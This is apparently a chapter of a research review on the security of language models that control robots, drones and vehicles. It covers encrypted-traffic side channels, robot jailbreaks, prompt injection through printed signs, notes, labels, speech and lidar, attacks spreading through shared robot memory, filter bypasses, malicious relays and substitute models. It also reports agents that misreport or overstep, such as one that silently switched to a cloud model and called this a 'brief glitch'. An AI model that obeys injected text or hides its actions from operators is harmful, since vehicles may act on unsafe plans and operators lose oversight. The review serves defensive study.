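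In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer could identify a single topic in encrypted traffic from 28 models. They sent each model 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with more than 11,000 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the size and timing of the encrypted answers. They estimated that if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the topic, an observer could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms for 17 of the 28 models. They extrapolated this from a test in which the topic was much more common, and real traffic is messier.

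*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that tries to recover whole conversations. The attacker first holds many conversations with the same application and stores the traffic pattern of each. A language model then guesses the victim's prompt and the answer from the stored conversations whose traffic is most like the victim's. In tests with medical and legal applications, this recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation. The attack may work better on a fleet of identical robots, because their requests are probably more repetitive than a patient's questions and an attacker could buy one of the robots to collect traffic patterns.

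In the newest of these experiments, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tested whether an observer who knew only the size, direction and time of each packet could identify the model, the kind of prompt and the work of a team of AI agents. They recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models and 2,838 jobs done by such teams. In an earlier experiment, Tang, Barradas and colleagues (2023), in *On the Feasibility of Fingerprinting Collaborative Robot Network Traffic*, recorded the encrypted traffic of a real robot arm while it picked up an object, poured water, turned on a switch or pressed a key.

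| Source | What the observer inferred | Accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pouryousef and colleagues | Which of ten models answered | 97.7% | 10% |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | Which of six kinds of prompt the user sent | 76.7% | 16.7% |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | The kind of prompt, from the answer's traffic alone | 67.4% | 16.7% |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | Which of ten kinds of task a team of agents was doing | Up to 90.7% | 10% |
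| Pouryousef and colleagues | The team's task, from one agent's traffic | 66.5% or 78%, depending on how the team was organised | 10% |
| Tang and colleagues | Which of four actions a robot arm was performing | 97% | 25% |

The results for teams suggest that someone who can watch only one drone in a group might still work out what the whole group is doing. However, the benchmark used office tasks such as coding and contract analysis, and one small model ran all the agents. Accuracy also fell from 83% to 52% when the observer trained on teams organised one way and then watched teams organised another way.

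A script on a workstation, not a language model, sent the robot arm high-level commands, such as to move in a straight line or close the gripper. Each kind of command produced a recognisable pattern in the traffic. For example, picking up and putting down an object produced two dense clusters of gripper messages. A remote model that issued the same commands as tool calls would probably produce similar patterns on the link to the arm.

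Tang and colleagues had only 200 recordings, and their observer owned an identical arm and knew it could perform only four actions. An observer would make more mistakes with a robot in a real home, which does many other things. Still, Gong and colleagues cite studies in which encrypted traffic from robot vacuums revealed when they were cleaning and, from that, the household's routines, which a burglar could use. An attacker who wants to drop or delay messages could also use traffic patterns to choose when to act, such as when a drone begins to land.

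According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, an observer needs a place on the path to record traffic and a classifier trained for each agent and each provider. Even then, they get only a probable answer. One such classifier, AgentPrint, introduced in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), identifies which AI agent produced a stretch of traffic. It scores 0.866 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. That is good enough to guess which product a company uses, but it would produce many errors on a whole city's traffic.

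These experiments may also understate how much an eavesdropper could learn from a vehicle's traffic. McDonald and Bar Or, and Pouryousef and colleagues, used text prompts, whereas a vehicle also sends compressed images. A busy street usually makes a larger file than an empty one, so the size of each upload could reveal something about the scene.

### Making the traffic less revealing

Providers can add random padding to each token, mix in fake packets, or send several tokens together. McDonald and Bar Or tested all three, scoring the classifier on a scale where 100% means it separates the target topic perfectly. Padding lowered its score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3% and typically doubled or tripled the amount of data. Sending five tokens at a time lowered it only from 98.2% to 94.8% for one model, but removed most of the risk for most of the others tested.

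McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably makes their attack impractical, though not necessarily later ones. The value of padding also depends on where a provider applies it. Zhang and colleagues examined seven common ways of deploying a model and found full defences in only one. OpenAI, for example, padded its web chatbot but not the programming interface that a robot would use. After hearing from McDonald and Bar Or, OpenAI and Microsoft added padding to their streamed responses.

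An operator can make the model a little harder to identify without the provider's help. Pouryousef and colleagues found that adding instructions around each prompt reduced the observer's accuracy at identifying the model from 93.2% to 69.5%. Changing how random the answers are reduced it to 75% at best. An observer who knew about either change could train on traffic that included it.

Streaming is mainly useful to people who are waiting for text to appear, and a robot's controller usually can't act on half a plan. For robots, it is therefore better for the server to finish the plan, pad it to a standard length and send it as one message. This hides the length of each token, and the robot waits no longer for a complete plan.

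The observer can still measure how long the answer took, which shows roughly how many tokens the model wrote. To hide that as well, the server could send every answer at a fixed time after the request. In the earlier example of a remote model that normally takes 1,340 milliseconds and has a two-second deadline, every answer would take the full two seconds. A car at 50 km/h would travel another 9 metres in the extra time, but the delay would matter little to a drone choosing its next field.

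Padding is harder to apply to a robot arm, which receives many small commands in quick succession. Tang and colleagues tested sending packets of equal length, and sending a constant stream of them even when the arm was idle. They found it difficult to hide the arm's actions without using too much of the network's capacity. Holding a command back to fit a fixed schedule could also make the arm miss its grip.

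## How can an attacker make the model itself give an unsafe answer?

An attacker can make the model produce an unsafe plan by influencing its input through a typed request, a printed sign, a spoken sentence or a line in a document. Encryption and authentication don't prevent this because they protect the prompt and the plan only in transit. The link and the server can work as designed and still deliver an unsafe plan.

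### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives its instructions and data together, whereas a well-designed database program receives them separately and would store a command typed into the surname box as a surname. The developer's rules, the operator's order, the scene description and the contents of any picture all reach the model as one long sequence, and it works out each new token from everything before it. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give their rules priority over text from elsewhere. This makes the model less likely to follow the wrong text, but its design does not rule that out.

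An attacker can make the model give an unsafe answer in two ways. In a jailbreak, the person giving the orders phrases a request so that the model does something it was trained to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, the order is genuine, but the attacker hides an instruction in material the model was only meant to consult.

Both are more serious when the output moves a machine. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but a robot may act on one within a second. Many commands are also dangerous only in certain places, so training a model to refuse harmful requests can't catch them all. A vehicle also can't ignore all the text it sees, because it has to obey stop signs and probably a roadworker's handwritten detour notice. It therefore needs some way to tell a genuine notice from a fake one.

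### Orders from the operator

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) introduces RoboPAIR, a method that automates the search for requests that get past a robot's refusals. One language model writes a request, and another scores the robot's response for harm. A third checks whether the robot could execute the response, because jailbreaks designed for chatbots tend to make the robot's model write an essay about a harmful act or call functions the robot doesn't have. The first model uses the scores to rewrite its request, for up to ten rounds.

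Researchers tested the RoboPAIR attack on NVIDIA's Dolphins driving model, using seven short road videos and no car, and on a wheeled Jackal robot with GPT-4o as its planner. They also tested it on the Unitree Go2, a robot dog already on sale, which took spoken orders through GPT-3.5. RoboPAIR often succeeded in every trial, on tasks that included hitting people and covert surveillance. Dorzhiev (2026) points out in *RIPA* that these tests used samples of only five. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate of about half, so the tests are stronger evidence that the attack can work on real robots than of how often it does.

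Newer models reject cruder attempts. Ramos Silva and Burke sent a forged "override" as the operator's request to eleven model configurations flying simulated drones, testing each configuration five times on each of two autopilots. The override ordered the model to cut the motors, climb to 5,000 metres and erase the flight logs. Only Grok 4.20 with reasoning turned off obeyed, cutting the motors in all ten trials. The same model refused every time with reasoning turned on, but one comparison can't show that reasoning protects models in general.

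In one trial, GPT-5.2 rejected the whole request in its written reply, then called an emergency stop function that cut the motors. If the drone were in the air, that call would matter more than the written refusal. The researchers still counted the trial as a pass, because a gap in their own software had let the call through without confirmation.

The test also used a single fixed override text, whereas RoboPAIR finds its successes by rewriting the prompt after a refusal. The result therefore shows that most current models refuse a blatant forgery, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a persistent attacker.

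### Signs in front of the camera

An attacker without access to the operator's channel can put up a sign for the model to read. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) found that plain wording often fails. A driving system based on GPT-4o ignored a sign telling it to proceed past pedestrians, but obeyed it when the same word appeared in different colours. Their method uses a language model to suggest wordings, then tests combinations of words and colours on sample images until one works across many scenes.

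The table shows the share of answers that matched the attacker's aim, without a sign and with one. The images in the first three rows were not used to design the signs.

| Decision | Images | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which roof a drone should land on | Simulator | 0%, then 71% | 22%, then 52% |
| What a car should do next | Road photographs, sign added digitally | 2%, then 82% | 33%, then 51% |
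| Whether a drone has found the right police car | Simulator | 0%, then 91% | 15%, then 67% |
| Whether a small robotic car should proceed | The car's own camera, printed signs | 4%, then 88% or 93% | 17%, then 54% or 42% |

The two results in the last row are for a sign on another vehicle and a sign beside it. Both measure wrong decisions about photographs, not collisions. The team separately ran the whole landing in a flight simulator, where the drone went to the unsafe roof in 92% of runs with the sign and in none without it.

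The attacker in these tests knew the system's task and standing instructions and could query the model in advance. Querying it in advance is easy when a fleet uses a public cloud model, because the attacker can buy access to the same model and practise on it.

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, tested a system closer to the ones this report covers. Their ground vehicle sent camera images to a server, where code passed them to a model and used its answer to steer the vehicle remotely. The attackers didn't know what the user had asked for. Using printed signs in offices and corridors and on an outdoor road, they succeeded 80% to 98% of the time against six models. Newer models have since replaced all six. Models were more likely to follow text that addressed them by the name in their instructions, and a commercial product's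 name may be publicly known.

The attack's success rate fell from 81–99% at one metre, depending on the model, to 5–36% at five metres. At a viewing angle of 60 degrees it was only 3–31%, although Ling and colleagues call the attack highly robust to angle. A slow robot driving towards a sign will eventually get close enough to read it, and for a faster vehicle the attacker can print larger letters. Ling and colleagues counted a success whenever the target word appeared anywhere in the answer, so a model that mentioned the sign and rejected it would have counted as fooled.

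The wording of an attacker's note strongly affects whether it changes a model's plan. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, put paper notes on a table under a robot arm's camera and asked models to plan how to sort fruit into baskets. They ran 5,670 trials on photographs of the table, without moving the arm. The notes changed the plan as the attacker intended in 27.0% of attacks on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. Notes worded like ordinary labels never worked. Notes that posed as an operator's override, a system update or a safety notice worked 57% to 80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini.

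More detailed orders made the attack more likely to succeed. Notes that proposed a different sorting rule always failed when the operator named only the basket. They succeeded in 20% of trials with GPT-4o and 38% with Gemini when the operator spelled out the full rule, apparently because there was then a rule to replace.

In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. This shows that the models had read the note, and that a monitor could look for plans that cite one. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that the models knowingly deferred to the note. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the required format put the explanation after the choice of basket, so it may be a justification added afterwards.

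### Labels, speech and laser readings

Outside text can also get into a prompt without a camera image. Dorzhiev tested several ways of doing this on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that runs on ROS 2. The robot passed the text on an object's label to a language model, which chose one of two zones to drive to. The attacker's label named the correct zone and then added an instruction to go to the other. Dorzhiev tested three wordings on five models, with 100 runs for each combination, and inserted the text directly into the software.

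The attack succeeded in 83.5% of these 1,500 runs. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B never followed a plain instruction to ignore what came before, but always followed instructions formatted to look like part of the system's own prompt. Llama 3.3 70B and the smallest model, Gemma 3n, followed all three wordings every time, so a model's size did not predict whether it would resist the attack. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the newest of the five, followed the three wordings in 99, 93 and 61 out of 100 runs each.

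These rates probably overstate the danger to a better-designed robot. The robot also relied on the label for its genuine destination, so the model had no separate, trusted order to check the label against.

To test spoken attacks, Dorzhiev generated audio files of the three attacks, transcribed each once with speech-recognition software and gave each transcript to DeepSeek-V4-Flash 30 times. The attacks succeeded 30, 30 and 29 times. The model followed the third attack even though transcription had destroyed its special formatting, so stripping suspicious symbols from a transcript offers little protection. The test used no microphone, and the attacks might succeed less often in a noisy warehouse.

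The last test used lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Dorzhiev published false readings inside the robot's software, which turned them into a written description of nearby obstacles and put it in the model's prompt. The robot turned or stopped as the attacker wanted in all 90 runs. This result reveals little about the model, because turning away from a reported obstacle is sensible. It does show that the system didn't compare the readings with another sensor or with the previous second's data. Dorzhiev acknowledges that an attacker with this access could command the wheels directly. False readings are harder to detect, though, because the logs show an obstacle that would explain why the robot stopped.

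### Documents and tools

The figures for attacks through documents come from office and factory software, not robots. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested instructions hidden in industrial documents that models used for tasks such as classifying hazards and planning maintenance. The attacks succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%). Instructions to falsify the result worked best, succeeding in 97% of attempts on maintenance planning. Similar attacks could affect a drone operator that uses a model to decide from such documents which aircraft are fit to fly.

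Attack success rates are lower for software agents that use tools, but *INFUSE* (2026) still reports that hidden instructions compromised 19.6% of attacked runs on average. No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of cases, and security-related tasks were not consistently safer than others. A robot's model may consult similar tools, sometimes in exchanges that the edge server cannot monitor.

### From one robot to its teammates

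When one model plans for several robots, text that reaches one of them can change what the others do. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) tested this in a simulated kitchen, where GPT-4o-mini directed one, two or three robots in jobs such as putting food in a fridge. The attacker wanted them to smash a mug and an egg or, in a harder version, to shut a knife in the microwave. The researchers inserted the attacker's text directly into the task or into a robot's observations, as if its camera had read a notice, and ran 252 trials in all. Two of the three researchers also worked on the single-robot threat analysis described earlier.

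A robot working alone carried out at least part of the attacker's goal in 54 of 80 runs. In ten of those it also finished its real job, so an operator who checked only whether the food was in the fridge would have missed the attack. Notices worked less well for longer goals. With the three wordings tested on both goals, robots completed 63% of the steps in the two-step goal and 15% in the four-step one.

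In tests with two robots, the researchers put a false contamination notice in only the first robot's observations. The second robot did some of the smashing in all five runs, although its own observations were clean. When only the second robot's observations contained the notice, the first robot did none of the smashing. With three robots, the harm again spread only from the first robot to the later ones.

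Nagaraja and colleagues say this happens because the model writes the first robot's action before it reaches the notice in the second robot's observations. But in their design, one request contains every robot's observations, and the model reads the whole request before writing anything. A simpler explanation is that the model tends to give extra jobs to robots later in the list. When both robots had the notice, the second averaged 7.2 destructive actions and the first 2.4. The samples are also very small. When the team repeated the test on the first robot, the second joined in three times out of five instead of all five.

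Choosing each robot's actions in a separate model request, containing only that robot's observations, reduced the spread from three runs in five to none. But the robots still shared an overall plan and a memory. The researchers used the memory to spread a false warning that presented destroying the egg as a way to protect the food the second robot was carrying. The warning entered the shared memory in all five runs and appeared in the second robot's written reasoning in four. In one run, that robot finished its job and then smashed the egg.

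The attack succeeded only one time in five, but it shows how a notice can affect a second robot through shared memory. The request used to choose that robot's actions contained a teammate's record of the notice rather than the notice itself, and the record looks like any other memory. Giving each robot its own memory, which Nagaraja and colleagues didn't test, would close this path, but the robots would no longer tell each other where things are.

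### Filters, warnings and attackers who adapt

Samarakoon and colleagues tried three defences against their paper notes. The first added a warning to the prompt, telling the model to ignore any text in the scene. The second sent the finished plan back to the same model in a new request and asked whether it followed the original order. The third found and painted over text in the image before the model received it.

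| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning in the prompt | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second check by the same model | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Painting over text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Painting over text in the image keeps the instruction from reaching the model, so this defence doesn't depend on the model's judgement. It suits a robot that sorts fruit, but a car can't use it, and neither can a delivery robot that needs to read door numbers. Burbano and colleagues make the same objection, citing flaggers, who use signs to give drivers safety instructions. They also doubt that checking who wrote an instruction can work in public, where a vehicle has to deal with strangers.

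The notes in the table were the same ones the researchers had used before adding the defences. A real attacker would change them, perhaps using lettering that the text detector misses but the model can still read. Dorzhiev tested altered attacks against a filter that searched each message for suspicious words and patterns, blocked any message naming both zones, and sent other doubtful messages to a second language model to judge. The filter stopped all three original attacks. Dorzhiev then wrote 19 disguised versions and tried each 30 times, and 58 of the 570 attempts redirected the robot.

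The overall success rate was 10.2%, but this average is misleading because two of the disguises accounted for every success. One worked 30 times out of 30 and the other 28, so an attacker who found either one would succeed almost every time. Both avoided the listed words, so the filter passed them and the second model never examined them. The filter blocked none of 20 harmless commands, but each of those named only one zone. It would have blocked a harmless order to carry a box from one zone to the other.

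Defences for office software have fared no better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with the defence in mind, that get past published protections against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some of those protections had originally reported stopping every attack, according to Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

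Dziemian and colleagues ran a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models with hidden instructions. None of the models controlled a robot. In most scenarios, the attack had to cause a harmful action and leave no trace of it in the model's final reply. Someone who checks only a model's own account of its actions may therefore miss an injection. The contestants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

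Those are rates per attempt, and an attacker can try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 138 tries for an even chance of beating the best model, and eight for the worst. Someone holding a sign at a junction may get only a few tries at a passing car, but can make the rest beforehand on the same public model. On the other hand, the contestants could read the whole conversation before writing their attacks, which someone at the roadside can't do.

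*Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026) proposes checking where each sensor report came from, whether it is physically possible and whether it agrees with other sensors before a model reads it. A report that a drone moved two kilometres in a second would fail, however it was worded. False readings within plausible limits are harder to catch, and these checks can't show whether a written notice is genuine.

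### Wrong answers without an attacker

Models also make dangerous mistakes when no one is attacking them. In the landing test by Burbano and colleagues, InternVL chose the crowded roof in 22% of scenes when no sign was present. A car or drone that relied on that model would need safeguards against its mistakes even without an attack.

Invented facts are the best-known kind of error, and some are harmless in a command system. In the main simulated flights by Ramos Silva and Burke, models made 14,769 tool calls. Four of those calls named tools that didn't exist, and the software rejected them immediately.

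Errors are worse when the model uses a real tool correctly, because the command is valid. The researchers asked each model to fly a drone 50 kilometres north, far beyond the permitted area. The models declined in 48 of 110 trials and sent the command in the other 62, where separate software blocked it. In another simulated flight, GLM-4.7-Flash had to find the nearest hospital, fly there and return. It reached the hospital, then created and activated a new flight boundary around it. The drone's software correctly enforced that boundary, blocking every command to fly home.

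A model can also repeat an error made by other software. A fault in the researchers' own software reported some missions as complete when they weren't, and the models treated them as complete. Fixing the fault helped, but in some later trials the drone still climbed above its launch point and went no further. The models had particular difficulty supervising a long flight. A fixed script completed a survey lasting nearly 38 minutes, while models given the same survey failed in six of nine scored trials.

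People who advise vehicles remotely also make mistakes of this kind. A Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. The assistant was authorised, so neither encryption nor an injection filter would have stopped the message.

If a language model replaced the human assistant, the operator could test it on thousands of pictures of school buses before it advised any cars, which is hardly possible with a person. But if the model still misclassified one kind of bus or light, every car in the fleet that requested help with it could get the same wrong answer.

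## Is the model safer on the vehicle, at the edge or in the cloud?

A misleading sign can fool a model wherever it runs. Placement matters more for attacks on the computer that runs the model, because it determines who can access that computer, what data leaves the vehicle and how many vehicles one break-in affects. Placement also limits how large the model can be, and no option is best on all four counts.

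### Four placements compared

| Placement | Who can reach the model | What leaves the vehicle | Vehicles one break-in affects | Strength of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the vehicle | Anyone with time alone with the vehicle, and whoever supplies its updates | Little in normal use, apart from logs | One, or the whole fleet through an update | Limited by weight, power and memory |
| Edge server | Its owner, maintenance staff and anyone who can open the cabinet | Images, position and orders, over a short link | Every vehicle it serves | Medium, and sometimes compressed |
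| Cloud | The provider's staff, holders of stolen logins, and other customers if the software has a flaw | The same data, sent to another company | Possibly several fleets | The largest models, often with extra filters |
| Mixed | Everyone above | Changes from moment to moment | Depends on the part | Strong when connected, weaker when not |

Tampering with one car's computer normally affects only that car. But every car in the fleet runs a copy of the same model, so a thief with one car can copy the model, look for signs that mislead it, and use those signs against the other cars.

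An edge server may be a laptop in a drone crew's van, where the crew can see it, or a server in a roadside cabinet. The roadside server combines the drawbacks of putting the model on the vehicle and in the cloud, since a stranger with tools can reach it, as with a parked car, and it serves many vehicles, as the cloud does.

A data centre has guards and full-time security staff, and it can run the most capable models. But Dorzhiev's tests with misleading labels showed that larger models aren't always harder to fool.

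In one kind of mixed design, a small on-board model does the routine work and passes hard cases to a larger one elsewhere. An attacker can influence which model answers. GateDrain pushed requests to the cloud, while dropped messages in Chen's design would push them to the weakest model. The operator therefore has to secure each model as if it might handle any request.

Another mixed design splits a single model, with the first layers on the vehicle and the rest on a server. The vehicle sends the model's intermediate results, which are long lists of numbers, instead of pictures and text. These numbers can still reveal the original input. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, cite research that reconstructed private prompts from them. They also point out that a compromised server could alter the numbers and so change the answer without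 modifying the model's weights.

### A home run by language models

In *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured some of these risks in a home automation system they used every day. A system that controls lights and switches is only an analogy for a vehicle, but it has similar parts: models that make decisions, messages that carry their commands, and devices that act on them.

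Three computers each hosted an AI agent. A Mac mini coordinated the others, an Android phone served as a mobile agent, and a small PC passed commands to the devices. The agents communicated through MQTT, a protocol designed for sensor readings. Every message goes to a central program, the broker, which forwards it to the computers subscribed to that kind of message.

The researchers sent the broker four kinds of message that a secure system would reject, and it accepted them all: one with no sender, one with a false sender, a copy of an old command, and one sent straight to a safety-critical channel, bypassing the agents' own logic. The messages travelled over an encrypted private network, which keeps outsiders away, but anyone with the broker's login could pose as any agent. When the agents behaved normally, all 100 commands that the team checked had a complete record of sender and time,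 so an operator who looked only at the logs would have found nothing wrong.

In 150 tests, a command took 116.7 milliseconds on average to go from the agent to a confirmed change in the device, and 95% of commands took no more than 152 milliseconds. These figures exclude the time the model took to decide. Zhan and colleagues consider this fast enough for monitoring software to catch a bad command before a door lock finishes moving, which takes about 500 milliseconds, but too fast for a person to intervene. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.6 metres in 117 milliseconds.

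The team then switched off the phone's Wi-Fi and made it reconnect through a USB cable. This took 35.7 seconds, including 33.6 seconds to restore the network connection. In a separate test, reconnecting to the broker took only about 9 milliseconds, so faster messaging software would hardly help. While disconnected, the phone's agent could not receive orders or report its actions, but it could still act. Zhan and colleagues regard 35.7 seconds as an upper limit, because a phone would normally switch to a mobile network and probably reconnect sooner.

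Two other failures surprised the researchers. After they sent their forged messages, the coordinating agent distrusted everything on the channel and refused genuine orders until a person confirmed them through a separate messaging app. An attacker might therefore lock out an operator just by sending obvious fakes, and a drone could then refuse an order to land. The agents also kept separate copies of shared information, which began to differ within minutes. The team fixed this with a shared store that records every change.

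### The silent switch to another model

Zhan and colleagues also sent the phone's agent 109 kilobytes of sensor data, more than its model could handle. The agent's software passed the request to Anthropic's cloud service without notifying anyone. The agent reported only a "brief glitch", and its messages to the other agents looked normal. The researchers detected the switch by recording network traffic, which showed ten lookups of Anthropic's address where there had been none.

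An attacker who can overload a model could deliberately trigger such a switch to another model. A vehicle with the same kind of fallback might send camera images to a company its operator never approved and follow plans from a model nobody had tested for driving. The operator can prevent this by listing the permitted models and making the software report every change. If no permitted model is available, the vehicle should treat the request as unanswered.

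### Does architecture matter more than the model's safeguards?

Zhan and colleagues conclude that the architecture of such a system determines its security more than any safeguard in the model or its prompt. Their experiments cannot support this comparison, because they tested no defences of either kind and excluded prompt injection and jailbreaks, the attacks that model safeguards are meant to stop. The experiments do support the narrower but useful claim that attackers can compromise a system through badly protected messages even when the model behaves well.

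Signed messages, replay protection and limits on who can write to each channel would have dealt with all four kinds of forged message, whether the models ran in the house or in a data centre, so placement did not cause the forgeries either.

The finding that the local design sent no data outside also needs qualifying, because it covers only traffic between agents and devices. Over ten minutes and 280 operations, the small PC sent nothing to external addresses, while ten calls to a cloud service sent about 65 kilobytes. But the three agents used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, which all run in the cloud. The researchers state that requests to these models went over the internet, so anything the agents put in a prompt still left the house.

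In their account of the fallback test, Zhan and colleagues refer to the phone's "local model", but they list Gemini 3.1 Pro as the model its agent used. If the list is right, the private data went from one cloud provider to another, not from a local system to the cloud. The test still shows software changing providers without telling the operator.

### Ways into the host

An attacker who controls the computer that runs the model can change a plan before the server encrypts and authenticates it. The vehicle then receives the altered plan from the right server with a valid authentication code.

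Attackers can get in through flaws in the software that serves the model. In August 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed a chain of flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's program for running models on servers. The first flaw revealed the name of a private area of memory, and the others let an attacker use that name to take over the server without logging in. The attacker could then steal the model, read its data or alter its answers. NVIDIA released a fix.

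Shared graphics processors add another risk. Cloud companies often separate customers by running their programs in containers, which are closed-off parts of one machine. In July 2025, Wiz disclosed a flaw in the NVIDIA software that gives containers access to graphics processors. It let a malicious customer break out of a container and take control of the whole machine, including other customers' data and models. NVIDIA has fixed the flaw. Edge servers can run the same software, and a company with servers in hundreds of roadside cabinets may take longer than a cloud provider to update them.

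An attacker with stolen credentials may not need a software flaw. A ground station identifies itself to a cloud model with a secret key, and anyone who has the key can use the account. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) report in *Your Agent Is Mine* that one leaked OpenAI key was used to generate 100 million tokens. Such use could run up the bill and exhaust the account's request limit, so that the fleet's own requests fail. The key alone would not normally let a thief alter plans meant for the vehicles, but an administrator's login might, because it can be used to change the standing instructions or the model.

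### Relays that change the answer

Some developers reach several cloud models through one relay, often because it is cheaper or more convenient. The relay's owner can read the prompts and change the tool calls. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the agent cannot tell whether a relay has returned the provider's exact response.

Liu and colleagues tested 28 paid relays and 400 free ones. One paid relay and eight free ones inserted malicious code into responses. Two relays attacked only under certain conditions, so a short test could easily miss them. Seventeen touched cloud credentials planted as bait. The team found these relays on online marketplaces and in public communities, so the rates are weak evidence about the large companies that a robotaxi firm would probably use.

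In another test, the researchers set up poorly protected relays as decoys. The decoys handled two billion tokens of other people's traffic, including 440 coding-agent sessions, 401 of which ran autonomously. In those 401 sessions, a malicious relay could probably have made the agent run commands without anyone's approval. A drone that executes tool calls from a cloud model faces much the same risk.

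Liu and colleagues found that no provider uses cryptography to guarantee that a response reaches the customer unaltered. Until providers do, connecting to them directly is safest. An operator who needs a relay could run it in hardware that proves which software it is running, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes.

### The wrong model behind the right name

A provider can also replace the model without breaking into anything. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways to save money that a customer would struggle to notice, such as using a smaller model when demand is high, compressing the advertised one, shortening its context or giving it less time to reason. Any of these could invalidate an operator's safety tests, because the fleet would no longer be using the system that passed them.

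In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, supply the models they advertise. Of 24 endpoints from three such services, 11 (45.83%) failed a test that identifies a model by its characteristic responses, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On a medical exam, the model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 37% of questions correctly, compared with 83.82% for the official one. Safety also changed unpredictably, with some endpoints giving less harmful responses than the official model and others scoring nearly twice as high for harm.

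Such a test can suggest which model is responding but can't prove it. Zhang and colleagues also left out official services and resellers that disclose their sources, so their results do not show that the major providers substitute models. A legitimate provider might still update a model under the same name. An operator should request a fixed version where the provider offers one, and repeat the safety tests whenever the model changes.

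Occasional substitution is harder to find because most responses come from the right model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a method that sends 200 requests and measures how surprising each response would be if the advertised model had written it. An audit costs less than $0.16 in service charges and takes a few minutes on a graphics processor. When 10% of responses came from a substitute, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each ordinary honest service. The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model to score the responses, which rules out most closed models. Nightly audits could reveal a dishonest provider over a few weeks, but they could not warn a car that its next plan came from the wrong model.

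### What compression does to refusals

An operator who keeps the model on the vehicle or a small edge server controls which model runs, but may have to compress it to make it fit. Quantization does this by storing each parameter with fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, and pruning does it by removing parameters that seem to contribute little.

Pruning and quantization can both damage a model's safety training without engineers noticing, because engineers usually judge compression by its effect on ordinary tasks. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model's refusals may depend on a small set of parameters with low values. Pruning may remove these as unimportant while the model still writes fluent answers. Quantization rounds every parameter, which can make the model comply with a borderline request it would otherwise have refused. It also makes hardware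 faults more serious, because one flipped bit in a 4-bit parameter can change the value by half or reverse its sign, and attackers have ways to flip bits in memory.

Huang and colleagues tested six small models on ten harmful prompts. After 4-bit quantization, the number of prompts refused fell from nine to eight for Gemma 2, but rose from nine to ten for Granite 4.1 and from two to three for Phi-3.5. Two other models showed no change, and the sixth had been compressed before the test. With only ten prompts, these results show no trend.

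Li and colleagues, from the same group, later ran a larger test with 100 harmful prompts. The table shows how many prompts each model answered only after compression and how many it refused only after compression. The second count is the total number of changed outcomes minus the first.

| Model | 4-bit: newly answered | 4-bit: newly refused | 20% pruned: newly answered | 20% pruned: newly refused |
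|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 10 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

In Li and colleagues' tests, compression changed which requests a model refused, but the results don't support their conclusion that it systematically weakens safeguards. Across the six models, 4-bit quantization produced 34 new answers and 46 new refusals. These changes are still a problem, because an attacker needs only one request that now works, and a new refusal could be a nuisance if it blocks a legitimate order.

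The test also recognised refusals crudely, by counting any response that contained a word such as "dangerous" or "illegal", so a harmful answer with a warning would have counted as a refusal. None of the prompts came from a robot's operator. A company that compresses a model for a vehicle therefore has to repeat its own safety tests on the compressed version.

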